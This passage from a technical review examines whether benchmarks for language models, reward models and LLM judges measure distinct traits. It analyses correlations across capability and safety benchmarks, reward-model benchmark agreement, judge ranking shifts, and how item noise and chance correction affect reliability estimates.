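The September 2026 study by Desai and colleagues, which covered 53 language models and 56 benchmarks, is the largest application of these ideas to AI benchmarks. The models came from 31 families, and those whose developers had published their size ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Seventeen benchmarks covered four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 covered seven safety concepts, such as refusal, bias and privacy. Desai and colleagues assigned the concepts themselves, using the categories of an earlier benchmark study where they could and the benchmark papers' descriptions elsewhere.

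They first removed eight benchmarks whose rankings they could not trust. Four were saturated, and the other four seemed to rank models by how well they followed an output format. In one of these, bAbI, models were told to answer in a single word, but the correct answer to 52 of its 1,000 items was a two-step route, such as "west north". Of the 53 models, 47 scored zero on all 52. This is a method effect, because a model could know the route and still fail.

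For the other 48 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between every pair and averaged the results within and between concepts. They also compared two statistical models on the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong items. Both give the probability that a language model answers an item correctly as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

This is the Bradley-Terry curve with the item's difficulty in place of a rival response. For two benchmarks, the shared-trait version gives each language model a single ability, while the separate-trait version gives it a separate ability for each benchmark. Desai and colleagues fitted both versions to 80% of the answers and used them to predict the other 20%.

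The predictions were scored by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted value than a randomly chosen wrong one. If the separate-trait version barely improves on the shared one, a single ability describes both benchmarks about as well as separate abilities do. A large improvement means the benchmarks require different abilities.

| Benchmarks compared | Mean gain in AUC from separate traits |
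|---|---|
| Knowledge with knowledge | 0.002 |
| Reasoning with reasoning | 0.016 |
| Reasoning with knowledge | 0.011 |
| Capability benchmarks with the same concept | 0.012 |
| Safety benchmarks with the same concept | 0.032 |
| Refusal with refusal | 0.021 |
| Over-refusal with over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Refusal with over-refusal | 0.062 |

Safety benchmarks with the same label often gave inconsistent results. The average correlation between benchmarks for the same concept was 0.29 lower for safety than for capability, and many correlations among benchmarks for refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content were close to zero or negative. These low correlations may reflect the last of Campbell and Fiske's three possibilities, that the trait is not a single thing.

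Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Tests of different concepts agreed with each other as well as tests of the same concept did. When summarisation, which did stand apart, was left out, the difference between the two averages was 0.00. In the table, reasoning benchmarks differ from knowledge benchmarks no more than they differ from one another, although both labels would have looked valid on convergent evidence alone.

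Refusal and over-refusal did separate, with an average correlation of −0.42 and by far the largest gain in the table. The gain probably overstates how distinct they are, because the shared-trait version assumes that a model with more ability does better on both benchmarks, so it cannot describe scores that move in opposite directions. A general readiness to refuse could alone raise one score and lower the other, but then the correlation should be closer to −1, unless the benchmarks were very noisy.

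### Concept against format

Desai and colleagues tested for method effects in two ways. The first used benchmarks of gender and racial bias. If gender bias is a real trait of models, two different benchmarks of gender bias should rank models more similarly than the gender and race sections of one benchmark do. Instead, sections of the same benchmark correlated on average 0.72 higher than different benchmarks with the same target. This test comes close to Campbell and Fiske's design, with the target of the bias as the trait and the benchmark as the method.

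In the second test, Desai and colleagues used a regression to predict the correlation between each pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. They distinguished three formats: multiple choice, free responses that a program matches against a correct answer, and free responses that a language model judges. The coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they reduced the formats to two, judged by a language model or not, the coefficient rose to 0.526 for format and fell to −0.058 for concept.

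The regression is weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because concept and format overlap heavily in the data. Language models judge the responses on every refusal benchmark except a multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, and on none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks. The two-format regression therefore comes close to comparing refusal benchmarks with all the others. Reasoning and comprehension benchmarks count as sharing a format but not a concept, and they rank models alike, possibly because both depend on general capability. That alone would make the regression favour format over concept. Only the multiple-choice SG-Bench test separates the two. It groups with other multiple-choice benchmarks and not with the other refusal benchmarks, which fits a format effect, but it is only one benchmark.

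Desai and colleagues repeated the analysis on older and newer models separately, and with a different judge for four of the benchmarks. The advantage of format over concept was larger among models released from October 2024 on, and changing the judge made no difference. The pattern is therefore unlikely to depend on old models or on one particular judge. Concept and format still overlap, however, and separating them would require new benchmarks, such as more refusal tests in multiple-choice form.

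### Checking the label on a single benchmark

The same correlations can show whether a benchmark measures something other than the trait it is named for. BBQ is a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one example, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

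An earlier factor analysis had grouped BBQ accuracy with reasoning, so Desai and colleagues tested this grouping. They calculated BBQ's average absolute correlation with reasoning benchmarks and subtracted its average absolute correlation with the other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with the reasoning benchmarks. As a control, they ran the same test on OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, which correlated more strongly with benchmarks of its own concept by at least 0.52.

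The BBQ result matters in practice because OpenAI and Anthropic reported BBQ accuracy as their only bias benchmark for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the relabelling test does not fully establish that BBQ measures reasoning. Several of the reasoning benchmarks are also multiple-choice, and the test doesn't account for format, so part of the similarity could come from skill at multiple-choice questions. The gym example makes reasoning a plausible explanation, but correlations alone can't rule out that skill as an explanation too.

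### A fully crossed study

In a fully crossed design, researchers measure every trait by every method, so traits and methods cannot overlap in this way. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to study language models that play a particular person. It measures six personality traits, including assertiveness, respectfulness and creative imagination, by three methods. In character, the model rated itself on a questionnaire, chose between fixed courses of action in 30 everyday situations, and wrote free answers to 18 prompts. Another language model scored the written answers.

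The main dataset had 75 personas, 40 of them fictional characters and 35 real public figures. Zhang and colleagues described each persona to the model in five different ways and used four models, which gave 20 separate matrices. With six traits and three pairs of methods, each matrix allowed 18 tests of Campbell and Fiske's conditions, or 360 in all:

| Condition | Tests that met it |
|---|---|
| Same trait by different methods correlates above zero | 99% |
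| That correlation exceeds those sharing neither trait nor method | 79% |
| That correlation exceeds those between different traits by the same method | 71% |
| All three | 68% |

Almost a third of the tests failed at least one condition, even though the average correlation for the same trait across methods was 0.73, a figure that alone would probably have led a researcher to accept all six traits. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, but creative imagination's correlation across methods was higher than its correlations with different traits measured by the same method in only 18% of its tests. On two further sets of 100 personas, drawn from real conversations with chatbots, 75% and 63% of the tests met all three conditions, and respectfulness and emotional volatility again passed every test.

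The 360 results behind the 68% are not independent, because the same 75 personas recur in all 20 matrices. One of the five descriptions also gave the model the persona's traits outright, which made agreement easier. The same model produced the answers for all three methods, so its tendencies could raise every correlation between them, as the overlapping methods did in the toy case. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. A tendency that shifted all six traits together would not explain why each trait usually correlated best with itself across methods, but tendencies specific to one trait might.

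### What carries over to reward models

Desai and colleagues studied language models that answer questions, not reward models, so their coefficients don't measure how strongly format affects reward models. Reward models don't answer multiple-choice questions or write free responses, and the study has no counterpart to the choice between pairs and best-of-four items. It uses language models as judges only to mark the answers, whereas JudgeBench tests the judges themselves.

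The correlations also depend on which models are sampled. Campbell and Fiske warn that correlations shrink when the people tested differ little on a trait. Conversely, a sample with such a wide range of model sizes raises them, so reward models closer in size could show weaker correlations between the same skills.

The findings are more relevant to judges, which are ordinary language models with a different task. GPT-4o did better on JudgeBench when the prompt told it to solve the problem before comparing the responses, so a judge's score probably depends in part on its own ability to answer. If reasoning and knowledge tests do not measure distinct traits in models that answer questions, one hypothesis to test is that they do not in judges either.

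The procedure needs only a table of scores, so it can be applied to reward models with little change, but no published study appears to have built a full trait-by-method matrix for them. RMB comes close to a small one because it tests both helpfulness and harmlessness with pairs and with lists. But GPT-4's ratings determine the right answers in both formats, so the methods are far from independent. With only two traits and two methods, the correlations also could not show how much of the variance is due to traits and how much to methods. A stronger design would add a third trait and at least one set of labels that does not come from a language model.

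## How far reward model and judge benchmarks agree

Without a full trait-by-method matrix, the best evidence on reward models is a table of scores from Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI. The table covers 24 earlier reward models, enough to work out how similarly any two of its seven benchmarks rank them. Researchers still use these benchmarks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) describes tests that include RewardBench 2, both parts of PPE, RMB, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) keeps the original RewardBench because it is popular, even though it is saturated.

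### Seven benchmarks and 24 reward models

The table below gives Pearson correlations calculated for this report from the published scores. The same models average 89.6% on RewardBench and 65.1% on RewardBench 2, but this difference doesn't affect the correlations. The calculation excludes the eight Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which one team trained with the same recipe.

| | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PPE Preference |
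|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.87 | | | | | |
| PPE Correctness | 0.49 | 0.47 | | | | |
| RM-Bench | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.61 | | | |
| JudgeBench | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.51 | | |
| PPE Preference | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.58 | |
| RMB | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The 21 correlations average 0.41 but vary widely. RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agree closely, and so do PPE Preference and RMB. But the benchmarks in one pair are almost unrelated to those in the other, with correlations from −0.03 to 0.16. The six reward models with the highest RewardBench scores rank 2nd, 5th, 6th, 10th, 16th and 24th on RMB.

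A single shared quality does not explain these correlations. If it did, the correlation between two benchmarks would be the product of their loadings, which are their correlations with that quality. Assuming equal loadings within each pair, the 0.87 correlation between the two RewardBench versions implies loadings of about 0.93, and the 0.80 between PPE Preference and RMB implies about 0.89. RewardBench and RMB should then correlate at about 0.93 × 0.89, or 0.83, but they correlate at only 0.05.

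The other three benchmarks, PPE Correctness, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, correlate with one another at 0.51 to 0.61 and have weak to moderate positive correlations with every benchmark in the two pairs. PPE Correctness and JudgeBench both use automatic answer checks, but their correlation with each other (0.58) is no higher than the correlation each has with PPE Preference (also 0.58), where the labels are users' votes.

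The agreement between the two RewardBench versions is unsurprising, because their authors overlap and Malik and colleagues designed the mathematics, safety and focus sections of the second version to improve on sections of RewardBench and RM-Bench. Different teams built PPE Preference and RMB, using different sources of labels, but these two benchmarks still agree better than the two halves of PPE, which come from the same team.

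*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* suggests that RewardBench may differ from the other benchmarks because its design favours reward models trained on GPT-4 preference data. This doesn't explain the matrix on its own. GPT-4 also labelled RMB, so models that had learned GPT-4's preferences should do well on both benchmarks, and the two would then correlate.

### How much depends on the choice of models

With only 24 models, the correlations are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.72 to 0.94 for the two RewardBench versions and from 0.58 to 0.91 for PPE Preference and RMB. For RewardBench and PPE Preference it runs from −0.43 to 0.37, so a modest relation in either direction is possible. A correlation must exceed about 0.40 for its interval to exclude zero, and 12 of the 21 correlations do.

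These intervals treat the 24 models as independent, but ten of them are built on 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 or 3.1, Meta's open language models, and four on Google's Gemma-2-27B. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. If the 24 models carried only as much information as 12 independent ones, the interval for the two RewardBench versions would widen to 0.60 to 0.96, and the one for RewardBench and PPE Preference to −0.60 to 0.55. The two intervals would still not overlap, but the gap between them would be only 0.05.

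A few unusual models can also shift correlations in so small a sample. The next table repeats the calculation for different sets of models:

| Benchmarks compared | All 24 | Without QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Also without InternLM2-1.8B | Only the ten 8B Llama models | All 24 plus eight Skywork-V2 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, RewardBench 2 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| PPE Preference, RMB | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
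| RewardBench, PPE Preference | −0.03 | 0.17 | 0.01 | −0.49 | 0.36 |
| RewardBench, RMB | 0.05 | 0.19 | −0.01 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| RewardBench 2, PPE Preference | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.07 | −0.37 | 0.48 |
| RewardBench 2, RMB | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.48 |

QRM-Gemma-2-27B, whose ranks conflict sharply, accounts for part of the split between the two pairs of benchmarks. Without it, the correlations between the pairs rise to between 0.17 and 0.34. InternLM2-1.8B, the smallest of the 24 models, has the opposite effect. It has one of the three lowest scores on every benchmark, which makes all the benchmarks look more alike. With both models removed, the correlations between the pairs fall back to almost zero.

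Rank correlations, which are less affected by extreme scores, show a similar pattern. Across all 24 models, they are 0.90 between the two RewardBench versions, 0.69 between PPE Preference and RMB, 0.16 between RewardBench and PPE Preference, and 0.04 between RewardBench and RMB.

The ten Llama models are a useful check because they are the same size and have nearly the same base model. The benchmarks within each of the two close pairs still correlate closely among these models, so neither correlation depends on large models beating small ones. Correlations between benchmarks from different pairs turn negative, but with only ten models, even −0.49 is compatible with zero.

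The correlations between PPE Correctness, RM-Bench and JudgeBench are less reliable. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scores highest of the 24 models on all three, and on JudgeBench it leads the next model by 3.7 points. Without it, the correlation between RM-Bench and JudgeBench drops from 0.51 to 0.35. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so sampling error alone can reorder models with similar scores.

### Models from the same team

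Adding the eight Skywork-V2 models raises every correlation in the table above. The correlation between RewardBench and PPE Preference rises from −0.03 to 0.36, but this figure pools two groups with very different correlations, so reading it as modest agreement would be misleading. Among the eight Skywork-V2 models alone, RewardBench correlates at 0.90 with PPE Preference and at 0.95 with RMB.

The eight models range from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, and the larger ones mostly do better on every benchmark. All eight also beat all 24 earlier models on PPE Preference, PPE Correctness and RMB. This gap explains much of the increase in correlation between PPE Preference and RMB from 0.80 to 0.94. Part of one model's scores may also come from fitting the benchmarks' labels.

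Malik and colleagues found the same contrast with reward models they trained themselves. Across 17 of these models, scores on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and the two parts of PPE correlate at 0.89 to 0.98. They report that RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agree less for other teams' models than for theirs. They suggest this is due to "metric capture", meaning that outside developers may have tuned their models to the first RewardBench.

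Metric capture may help explain why benchmarks agree more on models from one team, but a simpler reason is that these models share much of their training. If they differ mainly in the size or strength of the base model, their scores are likely to rise together on all the benchmarks. Models from different teams also differ in whose preferences they learned and how their developers adjusted the training objective, and these differences could raise scores on one benchmark while lowering them on another.

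The relevant agreement figure therefore depends on which models a developer is comparing. A developer choosing a size within the Skywork-V2 series would make much the same choice with any of the seven benchmarks, but RewardBench and RMB could lead to opposite choices among the 24 earlier models.

Liu and colleagues published their own correlation matrix in a figure, next to a plot of 31 open reward models. They conclude that RewardBench correlates positively with the other benchmarks overall, but that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 does not reliably raise scores on the others. In the 24-model matrix, RewardBench correlates positively with four of the six other benchmarks, but not with PPE Preference or RMB. The 24-model data also show that a higher RewardBench score may not carry over. FsfairX-LLaMA3 scores 84.7% on RewardBench and QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 scores 93.1%, yet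 their averages on the other six benchmarks are 64.6% and 64.1%. Liu and colleagues advise against judging a reward model by any single benchmark. Adding RewardBench 2 to RewardBench helps little, however, because the two rank the models in the 24-model matrix in nearly the same order.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Judges and reward models can do well on different benchmarks. In Liu and colleagues' table, GPT-4o beats all 24 earlier reward models on PPE Preference, PPE Correctness and RMB, but would rank only 18th among them on RewardBench. Finding out whether benchmarks rank judges similarly requires testing many judges in the same way.

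In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers on JudgeBench, RewardBench and MT-Bench. MT-Bench is a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot responses in which human experts chose the better response or declared a tie. Every judge used the same pairwise template, with the randomness of its output set to zero. The researchers also turned off or limited built-in reasoning in models that have it, so the results may not hold for those models in normal use. They collected about 541,000 judgments.

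They ranked the judges on each benchmark by Cohen's kappa. Eleven of the 21 moved by at least four places between benchmarks. These are the ranks of eight judges:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 20 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 18 | 18 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 12 | 6 | 3 |
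| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 17 | 5 | 10 |

The disagreement is mostly between MT-Bench and the other two benchmarks, JudgeBench and RewardBench. The rank correlation across all 21 judges, calculated for this report, is 0.50 between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, 0.51 between MT-Bench and RewardBench, and 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranks fifth on MT-Bench but second to last on JudgeBench.

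Norman and colleagues give two reasons why the benchmarks disagree. First, the benchmarks measure different constructs: MT-Bench tests agreement with human preference, JudgeBench tests objective correctness, and RewardBench tests whether a judge can tell chosen from rejected responses. Second, the judges score close together on MT-Bench, with kappas from 0.376 to 0.511, compared with 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 are ten places apart on MT-Bench, but their kappas differ by only 0.030.

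The two reasons are hard to tell apart in results from three generations of OpenAI models. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, kappa rises from 0.309 to 0.487 to 0.606 on JudgeBench but barely changes on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457). MT-Bench may not be sensitive enough to detect the improvement. Or the newer models may be better at finding errors but no better at predicting which response people like, in which case MT-Bench scores should stay flat.

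JudgeBench and RewardBench agree closely on judges but less closely on reward models. For the 24 earlier reward models, their rank correlation is 0.47, about half the figure for judges. The most likely reason is that the judges vary more in ability, which raises correlations. The reward models score between 57.5% and 70.2% on JudgeBench, while the judges score between 64.5% and 96.4% and include both an 8-billion-parameter model and some of the strongest models of early 2026. The gap in correlation therefore doesn't show that the two benchmarks measure the same thing in judges but different things in reward models.

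The shifts in rank also don't come from judges changing their verdicts between runs. Norman and colleagues had 17 of the judges repeat MT-Bench and JudgeBench three to five times. On average, a judge's agreement with itself was 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, where 1 is perfect.

Such consistency is no evidence that the verdicts are right, because a judge that always picked the first response would agree with itself perfectly. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, at 0.992, but it also had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges. When the researchers showed it each pair in both orders, the share of its verdicts that favoured the first position was 19 percentage points away from an even split.

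### Raw and chance-corrected agreement

The usual score for a judge is exact match, the share of its verdicts that agree with the labels. Norman and colleagues warn that exact match makes judges look much better than they are. On MT-Bench, exact match runs from 79% to 85%, but each judge's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 34 to 41 points lower. The average gap is about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

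Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

On RewardBench, the researchers randomly put the chosen response first or second, so guessing would match about half the labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact match of 95.6% should then give a kappa of (0.956 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.91. The published kappa is 0.898, so the correction for chance accounts for most of the gap between exact match and kappa.

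Correcting for chance agreement cannot account for most of the gap on MT-Bench between an exact match of 85% and the kappa values of around 0.48 that Norman and colleagues report. They put chance agreement at about one-third because there are three possible labels: first response, second response and tie. With that value, an exact match of 85% corresponds to a kappa of (0.85 − 0.333) / 0.667, or about 0.78. Chance agreement would have to be 71% for the formula to give 0.48.

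Ties probably explain the missing part of the gap between exact match and kappa. Norman and colleagues leave out the items that the human experts called ties when they compute exact match, but they appear to keep them for kappa. Picking a winner on those items would therefore lower a judge's kappa considerably without affecting its exact match. The two figures would then cover different sets of items, and much of the gap would reflect how badly judges recognise ties rather than how often they agree by chance.

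The scoring rule also affects the ranking within a single benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4 is sixth on MT-Bench by exact match and 13th by kappa. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which differs between judges, so it can change their order as well as lower their scores. Researchers therefore need to check that benchmarks' scoring rules treat ties the same way before comparing ranks across them.

### Reward models and text-evaluation metrics

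Researchers in machine translation and summarisation have long built models that score generated text, which they call evaluation metrics. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that metrics and reward models do much the same job in two fields whose researchers rarely learn from each other. He sampled up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and found that fewer than 10% of the citations went from one field to the other. He identified the fields by keywords, so the figure is approximate.

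The overlap allows another test of agreement: whether a model that does well on one field's benchmarks also does well on the other's. Gehrmann first took a translation task from RewardBench-M, a multilingual reward model benchmark. The task is to choose which of two translations human evaluators rated higher. On its hard items he compared CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, with the two language models that had done best:

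| Translation | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 71% | 62% | 59% |
| English to German | 61% | 69% | 68% |
| Chinese to English | 77% | 76% | 59% |
| English to Chinese | 80% | 79% | 86% |

Gehrmann stresses that the small metric does well on translations out of English. It clearly wins for Chinese and comes within a point of the best model for German. But it loses by 12 and 18 points on translations into English. The overall order of the three models therefore depends on which language pairs a benchmark includes, even though the task, format and label type stay the same.

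The second experiment used SEAHORSE, a large collection of human ratings of summaries. Gehrmann gave several language models the same instructions as the human raters and asked whether the source article supported each summary, using 7,793 test items. The best model's answers correlated with the human answers at 0.50, compared with 0.59 for an older model trained specifically on SEAHORSE data. The older model may have an unfair advantage, because it could learn quirks of the raters that are unrelated to whether a summary is accurate. Gehrmann notes that another study found the opposite in a similar setting, so it is still unclear whether general judges have caught up with specialised metrics.

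The experiment also shows that agreement between judges can be weak evidence of validity. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same answer on 89% of the items, but all the language models matched the human labels on only 70% to 74%. If two judges are each right 72% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they should agree on about 60% of items. The two models must therefore disagree with the labels on many of the same summaries. Gehrmann takes this as a sign that they rely on similar features of the text. Errors in the labels may account for some of the mismatches, since human raters agreed with one another on only 73% of items.

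## How much of the disagreement is noise

Random error is the simplest explanation for why benchmarks rank reward models differently. Every benchmark is a limited sample of items, and another sample of the same kind would give each model a slightly different score. Some labels are wrong, and some judges change their verdicts from one run to the next. If these errors were large enough, two benchmarks that measure the same quality could look unrelated. Item sampling error is too small to cause this for most of the seven benchmarks, but JudgeBench may be an exception.

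### How noise shrinks a correlation

Random error shrinks any correlation between two benchmarks, not only a perfect one, by the same factor:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

The true correlation between two benchmarks is the one we would observe if both had unlimited items. If it is 0.8 and the benchmarks have reliabilities of 0.2 and 0.98, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.2 × 0.98), or about 0.35. Nearly all of the drop from 0.8 to 0.35 comes from noise in the first benchmark, but a researcher who saw only the 0.35 might conclude that the benchmarks measure quite different things.

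Psychologists call this shrinkage attenuation. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root reverses it. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) traces this correction back at least to Spearman's work of 1904. The correction assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent, as *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes. Benchmarks can violate this assumption. JudgeBench and PPE Correctness both take questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, so a wrong answer in its key could affect both in the same way and make them agree more than they should.

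The correction is also unsafe when reliabilities are low or uncertain, because it then divides by a small number that is only a rough estimate. *Measured or Real?* (2026) demonstrates this with two scores that a model produces for training images. In 70 of 100 image classes, the corrected correlation between the scores was above 1 or below −1, which is impossible. The paper proposes correcting a correlation only if both reliabilities pass a significance test, and then dividing by the highest plausible reliabilities instead of the best estimates.

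### Reliability from the number of items

The number of items gives a rough estimate of a benchmark's random error. If a model gets a share p of n items right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). The 24 earlier reward models in the table by Liu and colleagues average 62.8% on JudgeBench. A model with that score has a standard error of 2.6 points on the benchmark's 350 items, or 2.9 if the four sections count equally, because each item in the small sections then counts for more.

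The standard deviation of the models' JudgeBench scores is 2.85 points. Chance alone could therefore produce nearly all of the spread. In terms of variance:

reliability = 1 − (error variance / observed variance) = 1 − 2.58² / 2.85² ≈ 0.18

With the larger error of 2.9 points, the estimate drops to zero. Much of the remaining signal comes from one model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B. The standard deviation of the other 23 scores is 2.43 points, less than the standard error of a single score. The JudgeBench ranking of these reward models could be mostly due to chance.

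The next table repeats the estimate for all seven benchmarks. When a benchmark has several comparisons per prompt, the calculation counts each prompt once, because those comparisons are not independent. For RMB, it counts only the lists.

| Benchmark | Items counted | Standard deviation of scores | Standard error of a score | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 4.80 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
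| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 10.26 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| PPE Preference | 16,038 | 2.64 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| RMB | 3,786 | 4.94 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| PPE Correctness | 2,555 | 2.79 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 | 2.71 | 1.26 | 0.78 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 2.85 | 2.58 | 0.18 |

Models' scores are spread about equally on PPE Preference and JudgeBench, but PPE Preference has 46 times as many items. Frick and colleagues leave out ties, which raises its standard error slightly above 0.39 points, but its reliability would stay close to 0.98. Disagreement among its voters adds random error to individual labels, but that error mostly averages out over thousands of items.

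Item noise therefore cannot explain why PPE Preference and RewardBench are almost uncorrelated. It would lower a true correlation of 0.8 only to 0.79, far above the observed −0.03. The observed correlation is still imprecise because it rests on only 24 models, and adding items to either benchmark would not fix that.

The same 350 JudgeBench items are far more reliable for the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested than for the reward models. The judges' exact-match scores have a standard deviation of 9.8 points, which gives a reliability of about 0.95. If the reliability for the reward models is 0.18, a true correlation of 0.9 between JudgeBench and RewardBench would appear as about 0.88 among the judges but only about 0.38 among the reward models.

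### Why shared items make these estimates too low

All the models answer the same items, but the standard error is calculated as if each had answered its own random sample. If the 350 JudgeBench items happen to be unusually hard, every score drops and the ranking stays the same. Sampling error affects the ranking only when the items happen to suit some models better than others.

Suppose every model gets the same 40% of items right and the same 15% wrong, and has about an even chance on each of the rest. The average score is 62.5%, close to the real average, but only the remaining 45% of items can change the order. The standard error relevant to ranking falls from 2.6 to 1.8 points, and the reliability rises from 0.18 to 0.60. The item-count estimates in the table are therefore closer to lower bounds. Weighting sections equally has the opposite effect and would reduce the RM-Bench estimate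 to about 0.7.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses the same principle when it tests how many tasks it takes to rank AI agents. Each trial gives all the models the same sample of tasks, so the comparison is paired.

A discriminative reward model normally gives a response the same score every time, so its scores on a fixed set of items have no random error. Error appears only when researchers generalise to new items. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026) makes the same distinction for tests of people. If the items are a sample from a larger pool, the error includes the interaction between items and people (some items suit some people better than others), and reliability is usually lower.

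JudgeBench's correlations with other benchmarks also suggest that its reliability is higher than 0.18. It correlates at 0.58 with PPE Preference, but if the two benchmarks' reliabilities were 0.18 and 0.98, their correlation could average at most 0.42. If 0.58 is accurate, JudgeBench's reliability must be at least 0.34, but with only 24 models, 0.58 could easily be an overestimate.

### How well a benchmark agrees with itself

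Researchers can get a better estimate by splitting a benchmark's items into two random halves, scoring every model on each half, and correlating the two sets of scores. Each half is noisier than the whole, so they estimate the full benchmark's reliability with the Spearman-Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), where r is the correlation between the halves. A correlation of 0.50 gives a reliability of 0.67. This method accounts for shared items automatically, but it requires each model's result on every item, and most published tables give only totals.

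A version of the formula for other test lengths gives a rough estimate of how many items JudgeBench would need to rank these 24 reward models well. A reliability of 0.80 would require about 6,500 items if the benchmark's present reliability is 0.18, but only about 930 if it is 0.60.

Reliability is also a baseline for judging correlations between benchmarks. If JudgeBench's reliability were 0.40, it would correlate as strongly with RewardBench (0.42) as with a new version of itself.

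*BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to rankings of ordinary language models. The BenchBrowser tool searches about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmarks for those relevant to a described use, such as "writing programs". For uses that already had a dedicated benchmark, Diddee and colleagues compared eight models' rankings on that benchmark with their rankings on the items the tool found. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders.

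The baseline is the average agreement, over 50 draws, between the ranking on the whole dedicated benchmark and the ranking on a random subset of it as large as the set of retrieved items. The difference between this baseline and the benchmark's agreement with the retrieved items is called rank divergence. A small divergence means that the ranking on the retrieved items differs from the benchmark's ranking only slightly more than the ranking on a random subset of the same size does.

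The divergence was small for some uses and large for others, and some rankings reversed, even though human annotators had confirmed that the items were relevant. On questions about Hinduism, the top models on a multiple-choice test ranked near the bottom when they had to complete a passage. Based on their reading of the items, Diddee and colleagues attribute such reversals to different scoring rules, different ideas of what the skill is, and a shift from recalling facts to applying them.

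Their baseline is somewhat generous because it compares a small subset with the full benchmark that contains it, whereas the other comparison is between two small sets with no such overlap. Noise alone could therefore create some divergence. As a check, Diddee and colleagues also compare subsets of equal size. Noise of this kind is unlikely to reverse a ranking, but Kendall's tau is a coarse measure with only eight models, which form 28 pairs.

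*Benchmark^2* (2026) proposes a more symmetrical baseline, the Stability Score. It takes 100 random samples of a benchmark's items, ranks the models on each sample, and averages Kendall's tau over all pairs of rankings. Scores above 0.7 count as high and scores below 0.5 as low. If a score like this were published for each reward model benchmark, readers would know how much agreement to expect before comparing one benchmark with another.

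### Judges that change their verdicts

Judges have another source of noise, because the same judge can give different verdicts on the same pair. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two responses 50 times for each of 29 tasks, with the response order varying at random. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a task differed from its most common verdict.

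The instability was concentrated in a minority of tasks. The median rate across tasks was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but the rate exceeded 20% on 28% of the tasks. On average, a majority vote needed 11 verdicts to have a 95% chance of matching the 50-vote result. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, so judges are probably more consistent on benchmarks where one response is clearly better.

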